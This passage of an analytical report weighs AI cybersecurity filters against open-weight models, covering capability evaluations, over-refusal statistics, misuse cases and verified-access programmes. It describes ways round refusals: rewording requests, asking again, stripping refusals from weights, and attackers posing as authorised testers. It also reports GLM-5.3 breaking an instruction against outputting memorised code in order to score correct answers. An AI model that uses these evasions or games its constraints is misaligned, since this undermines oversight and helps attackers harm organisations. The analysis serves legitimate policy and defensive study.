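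Professionals can also get around a refusal without switching to an unfiltered model. When techtipsy's one-line fix was blocked, the engineer finished it with another company's commercial model. ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, reworded its request instead. Its team asked AI agents to investigate whether someone had exploited a known Windows flaw, and many models refused when the request named the flaw by its CVE number. The team then described the same job as a server making connections that it shouldn't, and set out the steps. Most of the models completed that version, although one major model still refused.

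### Is use growing?

Usage is probably growing, but public figures don't show by how much among security professionals. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rose rapidly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Those charts cover all kinds of developers. GLM-5.2 had also been out for only about a month, so its usage started from zero, and some of its users may have switched from other open-weight models.

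Hugging Face ran its model on its own machines, and OpenRouter can't count that kind of use. Download counts would include some of it, but one download can serve a thousand analysts, and an automated system may download the same files every day. Surveying the same security teams with the same questions each year would avoid both problems.

Lawfare reports that vulnerability researchers have become better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even ones less capable than the newest closed models. This gives experts a reason to use open-weight models more.

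### How far behind are open-weight models?

A professional can switch only if the other model is good enough. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the gap. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

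AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Newer models have since changed the results on both sides. In a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

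GLM-5.3 then improved sharply on its predecessor at writing exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected defenders. In the scores relayed by *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance.

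Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and evidence that a rival's model is dangerous helps justify Anthropic's own caution. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 strong. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Irregular, a security testing company, ran it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

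Closed models have advanced too. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built, so the July estimate may no longer hold. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, which suggests it is still unreliable on long attacks.

### What filters do to the closed models' lead

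Official testers measure closed models in a form that most professionals can't buy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with American models whose external filters were switched off. That is the right way to measure ability, but it overstates how useful those models are to someone who has to work with the filters on.

The usefulness score from Jones and colleagues, which multiplies the share of tasks a model solves by the share it doesn't refuse, gives a rough correction. If the open-weight model refuses nothing, a closed model loses its lead once its filters block this share of tasks:

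break-even block rate = 1 − (open-weight model's score ÷ closed model's score)

The table applies this to two of CAISI's tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gets credit for partial progress. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench score | CTF-Archive score | Break-even block rate, ExploitBench | Break-even block rate, CTF-Archive |
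|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | 47% | 44% |

Opus 4.8 scored much higher than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, but a filter that blocked 44% of those tasks would erase the lead. This assumes that a blocked task yields nothing and that the filter blocks easy and hard tasks equally often. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, Opus 4.8 refused more than three-quarters of requests for proofs of concept, far above 44%. Someone who mainly writes exploits and has no verified access could do better with GLM-5.2.

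Most security work gives professionals little reason to switch to an unfiltered model. The eight models that Yang and colleagues tested fully answered nearly every clearly benign security question, so someone who mostly asks such questions would get almost no extra answers by switching, and the answers would be lower in quality.

"Unfiltered" is also a slight exaggeration. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in CAISI's test, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's requests, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. People who have a model's files can also retrain it to stop refusing, which AISI says is often easy. Professionals with legitimate tasks will seldom need to do this.

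According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's files by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the files are now public under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 users don't have to register, unlike users of the strongest American models for exploit work.

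### Bianco's case for a fallback model

Bianco's article for Cisco Talos makes the fullest argument for preparing to switch. He notes that few security teams can afford to build and run a leading model, so they rely on a handful of providers for the "brain" of their operations. The providers' filters protect the general public, but they can also stop a security team from unscrambling malware or understanding an exploit, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

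Bianco thinks closed models used to be worth their restrictions because they were so much better at reasoning and writing code. He says open-weight models have since closed most of that gap, while the filters on closed models have become stricter. He concludes that a security team needs "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what its AI may do. The team can get this by keeping a second model ready for when the first one refuses, or by using a model that never refuses. He says the team should record how often its models refuse so that it can decide what it needs.

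The weak point is his claim that defenders get less and less of an advantage from closed models in return for accepting the restrictions. He is probably right about exploit writing, where the filters can cancel out the closed models' lead, but those models are still ahead on code review and general questions, which they usually answer.

This is a good reason to keep the log of refusals he recommends, sorted by type of task. If a team finds that its model refuses 2% of its log analysis and 60% of its exploit checks, it could keep the closed model for log analysis and send only the exploit checks to a fallback. That would need far less computing power than moving everything. The provider's published rules can't replace such a record, because Anthropic lists log analysis as benign, but Hugging Face's requests failed anyway.

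Bianco also says that running a leading model in-house is unrealistic for most teams, which makes his advice harder to follow. A small team would probably have to rent computing power, use an open-weight model that another company hosts, or settle for a smaller model.

### Other reasons to switch

Even if closed models never refused anything, professionals would have reasons to use open-weight models, such as their lower price. AISI calculated that a full attempt at its simulated network, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A professional whose agent scans thousands of programs could save a lot of money by using an open-weight model.

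Secrecy also matters to companies other than Crowdfense. Hugging Face's log contained live credentials, and a penetration tester's files may describe a client's unfixed vulnerabilities. But it is hard to get both full secrecy and the low advertised prices, because those prices are for models hosted by another company, which receives the data. A team that keeps its data in-house has to pay for its own hardware.

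AISI adds that users can adapt an open-weight model to a particular job, and that no provider can change or withdraw it later. When export controls took Fable 5 offline in June, every team that had built its tools around the model lost access to it, including teams whose work the filters had never blocked.

The reaction to that withdrawal also shows how much professionals value the closed models. gmt8press' *Cybersecurity leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes a letter in which security leaders, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that losing the model would hurt defenders more than attackers. They wanted it back even though Anthropic had described its launch filters as stricter than ideal. But GLM-5.2 came out after the letter, so the signatories had weaker alternatives than security teams have now.

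Some teams want several models because each one misses things. TechTarget reports that in tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A team with that result would have good reason to add an open-weight model even if its first model answered every request.

So a security team's use of GLM-5.3 doesn't by itself show that the team chose it because of a filter. Hugging Face's case is stronger evidence, because the company switched only after filters had blocked it. But this was one investigation, and Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's verified-access programme, so it didn't give up on closed models.

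### What would show that refusals are the cause?

Anthropic made Fable 5's filters stricter on 1 July and loosened them for Fable 5.1 in September. If refusals push security teams to open-weight models, their use of those models should have risen faster after the first change and more slowly after the second. But GLM-5.2 came out two weeks before the stricter filter, and GLM-5.3 came out between the two changes, so use could have risen because the new models were good.

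A comparison group would help to separate the effect of better open-weight models from that of a stricter filter. It should consist of people who care about price and quality as much as security teams do but rarely get blocked, such as developers of online shops. Suppose, using invented figures, that open-weight models' share of the work rose from 20% to 32% among security teams and from 20% to 28% among shop developers. Better models would account for roughly eight percentage points of the security teams' increase, and the stricter filter for about four. The estimate for the filter would be too high if the new models had improved more at security work than at building shops, as GLM-5.3 may have done.

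The products that TechTarget describes could provide more direct evidence. Software that sends a refused request to a second model can log both the refusal and which model received the request, so a vendor could count how many refused requests went to an open-weight model. This count would miss teams that had grown tired of refusals and sent their exploit work to the open-weight model first.

Surveys that ask people why they switched models are easier to run but less reliable, because someone who is angry about a block will remember it better than a gradual fall in prices. Researchers would learn more by asking which model a team used for each of its last ten jobs, whether another model had refused the job first, and whether the team would have gone back to that model if it had stopped refusing.

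The randomised trial of approved applicants that could measure lost output would also provide the strongest evidence here, if it recorded which other models they use. If their use of open-weight models fell after the filters loosened, refusals had been causing some of that use. If it stayed the same, price, secrecy or habit would be more likely explanations.

### The costs of switching

Hardware is the most obvious cost. Bansal's *First Look* lists GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. In the compressed form that CAISI used, each parameter takes up one byte, so the model needs about 753 gigabytes of memory just to load. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI ran it on, has 141 gigabytes, so a team would need at least six. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fit on three at the same compression. Further compression can reduce the memory needed,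 usually with some loss of quality.

An incident responder also needs a model that can read an attacker's text without following the instructions in it. None of the publicly known injection attacks in CAISI's test took control of GLM-5.2. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. A team that switches models to avoid its provider's filters may therefore need its own injection detector, which would also produce false alarms.

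Penetration testers need a model that stays within the limits their client has set. Pogorelec reports that Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. The instruction didn't concern a client's systems, but a model that breaks one restriction to finish a task might break another. Irregular advises organisations to test how well a model follows such restrictions before giving it more freedom.

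No provider monitors a local model for misuse. If an intruder or a dishonest employee uses a company's own copy to plan an attack, the company can detect it only from its own records. The company therefore has to do its own monitoring, and a small team may not have the time.

Some of the risks are legal or come from the supply chain. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, meaning that Z.ai trained it on their answers without permission. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the suggestion is unproven, but a cautious legal department might still object. Some clients may also forbid Chinese software. And anyone can alter an open-weight model and upload the result, so a team that downloads a stranger's copy with the refusals removed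 has to trust that the stranger changed nothing else.

Despite these drawbacks, Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience in cybersecurity.

### Does switching help or harm security?

The answer depends partly on whether a team replaces its closed model or adds a second one. If two models each find 40% of the flaws in a program, and their successes are independent, together they find 64% (1 − 0.6²). Palo Alto Networks found little overlap between models, which suggests that a second model could help about that much. A team that replaces its closed model with a weaker one in frustration will probably miss more flaws, at least in work that the filters rarely block.

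Switching to an unfiltered model can also let a team do work that would otherwise not get done, as it did at Hugging Face. For a team in that position, a weaker model that answers is more useful than a stronger one that refuses. But attackers can download the same models, so this doesn't show whether defenders as a group are better off.

Some people in the American debate over Chinese open-weight models now argue that refusals drive defenders away. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". In the same article, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, says the filters create an opening for competitors, but he wants AI companies to control who gets which abilities rather than simply remove the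 filters.

The dispute is awkward for people who want strict filters and also want Americans to avoid Chinese AI. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls advanced Chinese systems a serious and growing threat to US national security. Stricter American filters increase American companies' reliance on those systems if refusals cause much of the switching, but if price and secrecy cause most of it, looser filters would win back few users.

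According to Axios, the Trump administration appears to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. Strict limits on their use could take the fallback away from law-abiding security teams, but neither Z.ai nor the government could recall the copies others have already downloaded.

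## What do the filters prevent?

Spies, extortionists and a lone political activist have used hosted models, which run on an AI company's servers, in real break-ins. Filters are meant to stop such people. The filters' benefit depends on how much damage an attacker could still do with an unfiltered model.

### Break-ins with hosted models

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group got into a handful of the organisations. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't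 work, which may have limited the group's success.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Who | What they used Claude for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Phishing, copying mailboxes, and rebuilding malware when security software detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
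| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Finding exposed passwords and keys, then stealing customer data | Data from about 200 companies through one software supplier |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching security products for unknown flaws, and breaking into networks | About 50 organisations targeted |
| One French-speaking activist | Attacking political parties, media and think tanks | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 |

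Other companies have found attackers too. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banning accounts that probably belonged to Russian-speaking criminals who were developing malware. In May 2026, Google announced that it had caught an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that.

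Such reports mostly show where filters failed, because an attack stopped at the first request rarely becomes a case study. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and points to the safeguards on those models. But Fable was available for only about two months of the period, and Mythos only to approved users. Investigations also take time, so some misuse may not have been discovered yet.

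*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, and 84% had used it to avoid detection. Only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network, but those accounts had the highest average risk scores. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

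These figures seem to support Anthropic's decision to prohibit malware development and evasion even when a defender asks, but the evidence is partly circular. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its rules, so a sample of banned accounts will contain a lot of what the rules prohibit.

### Attackers who say they are testers

The operators of the 2025 spying campaign told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were doing defensive tests. Google Cloud reports that attackers told Gemini they were security researchers or students in a hacking competition, and that the story worked in at least one case.

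Some attackers may also do legitimate security work. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

So a stated good purpose can't be enough to unlock dangerous help. How much it should count depends on who says it:

odds of malice after the claim = odds before × (share of attackers who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

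In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 requests for an exploit is malicious, and 60% of attackers but only 20% of honest users say they have permission. A request that includes this claim then has triple the odds of being malicious, about 3 in 1,000. If both groups made the claim equally often, it would not help the filter distinguish them.

This could be one reason some models refuse more often when users say they are authorised, although the models may just be reacting to the wording. Even in the example, about 997 of every 1,000 people who claim permission are honest, so a company that treated the claim as proof of malice would make a worse mistake than one that ignored it.

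### What the filters hold back

The research organisation RAND has tested how much AI helps people who aren't hackers. In its first study, beginners and more technical users had eight hours to solve a set of hacking challenges using the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant help, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on the same challenges. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a program got stuck.

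The researchers gave these instructions themselves, so the second study doesn't show that a beginner would do as well. Nobody was defending the targets either. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders, an effect such challenges can't measure.

The result is also a weak argument for filters, because anyone could buy access to these models, and whatever safeguards they had did not stop them from solving the challenges. Allowing this was reasonable, since the challenges were practice exercises. The open-weight GLM-5.2 now performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on short security tasks, so a beginner who can get it running may not need Claude.

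The strongest current models can do much more. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest simulated company network it has built. The institute's earlier networks had a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

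| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. The institute agrees with OpenAI that both models reach the company's "Critical" grade for hacking ability. A model meets that grade if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

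The institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder that needed 15 hours. But the break-in cost only $168, and an attacker could try many companies at that price. The test shows what kind of attack OpenAI's filters have to prevent, but not how well they prevent it.

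### Ability without skill

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), Bruce Schneier argues that such models are dangerous because they separate ability from skill. He recalls the hacker group L0pht, which told the US Senate in 1998 that it could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but a real attack would have required expertise. The number of possible attackers grew when "script kiddies" began using tools that other people had written, and AI is making it grow much faster.

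Schneier says that any doctor could explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and any bridge engineer could explain where to put explosives to destroy a bridge. He thinks murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because their long training also teaches them a moral code. Someone who gets the same ability from a model hasn't had that training and may not belong to a profession whose rules they would want to follow.

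A commenter on the essay suggests instead that years of study and supervision deter or weed out people with dangerous impulses. AI would remove that barrier too. In either case, a filter partly replaces a safeguard that training used to provide.

Some of Anthropic's cases fit the argument. The activist did alone what would once have taken a team, and across the 832 banned accounts, technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). The two Chinese undergraduates fit less well, because they were on their way into the profession and it hadn't restrained them. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

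Schneier doesn't think filters will work in the long term. He says that smaller open models, especially when used in groups, are already as good as the leading companies' models, and that people will pass them around without any guardrails. He is probably right that they will spread, but he overstates how good they are. On average, the open-weight Kimi K3 got only about halfway through the AI Security Institute's older and much easier simulated network.

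### Do filters burden defenders more than attackers?

Critics such as Olejnik, whom Reuters quotes, think that filters put defenders at a disadvantage. Their argument has four steps:

1. Attackers can use models that have no filters.
2. Defenders who work for companies often can't.
3. A filter on a hosted model therefore takes more from defenders than from attackers.
4. So filters make security worse.

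The first step is true. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers are combining free attack software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). OpenAI agrees that attackers don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm.

Many attackers still want hosted models. Some of this demand has little to do with quality, since a stolen account lets the attacker work at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. But one Russian-speaking criminal was trying to get an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that this person tried more than a dozen approaches without success and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal presumably thought the free models were not as good.

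The second step holds for many companies, such as a hospital that lacks the hardware for a large open-weight model or a firm whose clients forbid Chinese software. It holds less well for a company like Hugging Face, which could switch within days. Defenders also face limits other than filters. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the NCSC's David Chismon warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason he has given, which looser filters wouldn't fix, is that automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

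The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because an attacker who has an alternative can still lose something when a filter blocks them. If the hosted model can break into a hardened network and the open one can't, the filter takes that ability away from the attacker, which is a large loss. If both models can do it, the attacker loses almost nothing, while a defender who can't switch loses the model's help completely.

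Hosted models also let companies see what attackers are doing. Anthropic eventually detected the Chinese group's sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned victims and worked with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company would have seen the activity.

This is a better argument for monitoring than for blocking, since a company can watch for attackers without refusing any requests. But monitoring alone can catch attackers too late. The Chinese group went unnoticed long enough to launch its campaign. Bans also have limits. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and disabling a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it.

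Whether the fourth step is right depends on how much harm the filters prevent.

### How much harm do they prevent?

The relevant quantity is the harm that filters prevent beyond what attackers could do anyway. For a group of similar attackers, a simple version is:

added harm prevented = share of attempts stopped × (harm with the hosted model − harm with the next best option)

Suppose a gang could break into ten companies a month with an unfiltered hosted model and seven with an open-weight one. If a filter stopped 90% of its attempts with the hosted model, the gang could switch to the open-weight model for those, so the filter would prevent 2.7 break-ins a month (0.9 × 3), not nine. It would prevent none if the open-weight model were just as good, and all nine if the gang couldn't get any other model to work and had no skills of its own.

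Nobody has measured this quantity for a real filter. The last column of the table is therefore a rough judgement.

| Help that a filter withholds | What an attacker could use instead | Added harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a hardened network without human help | No open-weight model known to be as good | Probably large |
| Writing exploits for known flaws | GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in one test | Moderate, and probably shrinking |
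| Scanning for unpatched systems and trying stolen passwords | Cheap open models with free attack software | Small |
| The tasks in Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Weaker models that could do the same | Close to zero |

The attacks seen so far are mostly in the third row. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive abilities. Almost a year later, Anthropic said that its own cases involved familiar attacks using stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. The main change was in speed and cost. One attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

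The NCSC gave a similar account in November 2026. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI, but said the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools are faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person, but also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

This evidence doesn't show how much the filters prevent, because all of it comes from a period when filters were already in use. If they keep most attackers away from the strongest models, we should expect attackers to use cheap open models for noisy, familiar attacks. We should expect the same if the filters are useless and attackers simply prefer whatever is cheap.

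Researchers could separate the two explanations with an experiment that gives beginners the same simulated network and one of three models: a leading model with its filters on, the same model with its filters off, or the best open-weight model. If beginners did no better with the filters off than with the open-weight model, the filters would be preventing little. The experiment should also include a team defending the network, since an attack that works on an undefended network may fail when people are monitoring it.

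Even a filter that only delays attackers can be valuable. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading ones by several months in hacking ability, and defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws.

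The people whom filters protect are not the same people they hinder. Better filters might prevent the theft of a company's customer records but delay a penetration tester's work by an afternoon. No one has a reliable total for the benefits or the harms, so we can't say which is larger overall, but they are easier to compare for particular kinds of request. When filters blocked Hugging Face's log analysis, they delayed a real investigation, and it is hard to see what harm they prevented, because the log described an attack that had already happened. Blocking requests to carry out an unsupervised attack on a hardened network also stops some honest penetration testers, but it denies attackers a capability they can't easily get elsewhere.

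The benefit of blocking searches for software flaws is harder to judge because attackers and defenders both need to do them. If a filter keeps attackers from using a leading model for six months but also stops defenders from using it to find flaws in their own software, those flaws will still be there when an equally capable open-weight model is available.

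## Should a filter judge the person or the request?

When a penetration tester types "my client has agreed to this", the sentence is almost no evidence of permission, because attackers type it too. With verified access, users prove to an AI company, outside the prompt, who they are and what work they do, and the company then loosens the filters on their accounts. By contrast, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, developed at Irregular, that bases decisions on the technical content of each request and disregards what users say about themselves.

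Verifying users can change whether a filter should block a request under the rule p > C ÷ (C + H). In the earlier example, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. If 1 in 1,000 anonymous requests for an exploit is malicious (another invented figure), it should block them all. If verification keeps out 99% of the attackers and none of the honest users, only about 1 in 100,000 requests from approved users is malicious, and the filter should allow them. But if verification keeps out only 80% of the attackers, about 1 in 5,000 is malicious, and the filter should still block them.

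### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to the Mythos models. It began with about 50 participants and added 150 in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The original Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted users.

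Anthropic merged the two on 6 October. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure doesn't show how many they would have found with an ordinary filtered model.

The new programme has three tiers, and each includes the latest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

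| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
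| Main evidence | Identity, and a description of the work | Also proof of a professional testing team | Also authority to test such systems, and a review that involves the US government |

Individuals must show a passport or other official photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team access can qualify with one strong credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

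Applicants for Defense access must state that they use a second sign-in step and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys, and the sign-in method must resist phishing. The Red Team tier adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Customers who already have an exemption can keep it for their internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

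Some requests stay forbidden in every tier, including requests for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), extortion, and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a customer approved under the old programme, shows that approval covered only the uses described in the customer's application.

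The Defense tier includes incident response and malware analysis, which Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classed as benign work that anyone should be able to do. Yet *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic is therefore asking people to verify themselves, in part, to avoid blocks that would be mistakes under its own rules.

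### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Users could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026). OpenAI still forbade data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less security work, and in May it gave some defenders of critical infrastructure a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

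In August, OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds specialised cybersecurity models for penetration testing and exploit writing. Users need another approval for the most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms their identity when they sign in.

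Blue no longer helps with OpenAI's newest models. As of late 2026, OpenAI loosens the filters for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but not on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. So an independent researcher has to choose between a stronger model with the standard filters and a weaker one that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working to bring Blue to Astra. Anthropic is more generous, because it lets individuals with Defense access use Mythos 5.2.

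### One task at different levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to a request depends on the user's access. Its examples involve a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites.

| Request | GPT-5.5, ordinary account | GPT-5.5, Trusted Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and document a proof of concept | Blocked, or refused with an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions | Built a vulnerable practice server and a working exploit | Not shown |
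| Run the exploit against a live web address | Not shown | Refused, but offered to help check the user's own systems without an exploit | Built the tool and tested it on the practice server |

Neither request mentioned who owned the target or whether the owner had agreed, so the responses differed only because of the user's level of access. Judging by access spares honest testers from having to find the right wording. But someone who stole an approved account could have sent the same requests and got the same help.

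OpenAI chose these examples itself, but its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from a larger internal test. The test measured how often models responded to advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
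| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference. According to OpenAI, Blue removes the filters around the model, so the remaining refusals come mostly from the model's own training. OpenAI doesn't intend Blue for this kind of work, but it is the only tier individuals can apply for.

A higher completion rate isn't always better, since some of these requests are dangerous. In one example, a user asked for a Mac program that would read the browser's stored login data without triggering the usual password prompt, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. Either a red team (a group that imitates real attackers) or a thief might want such a tool.

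### Why the companies set these conditions

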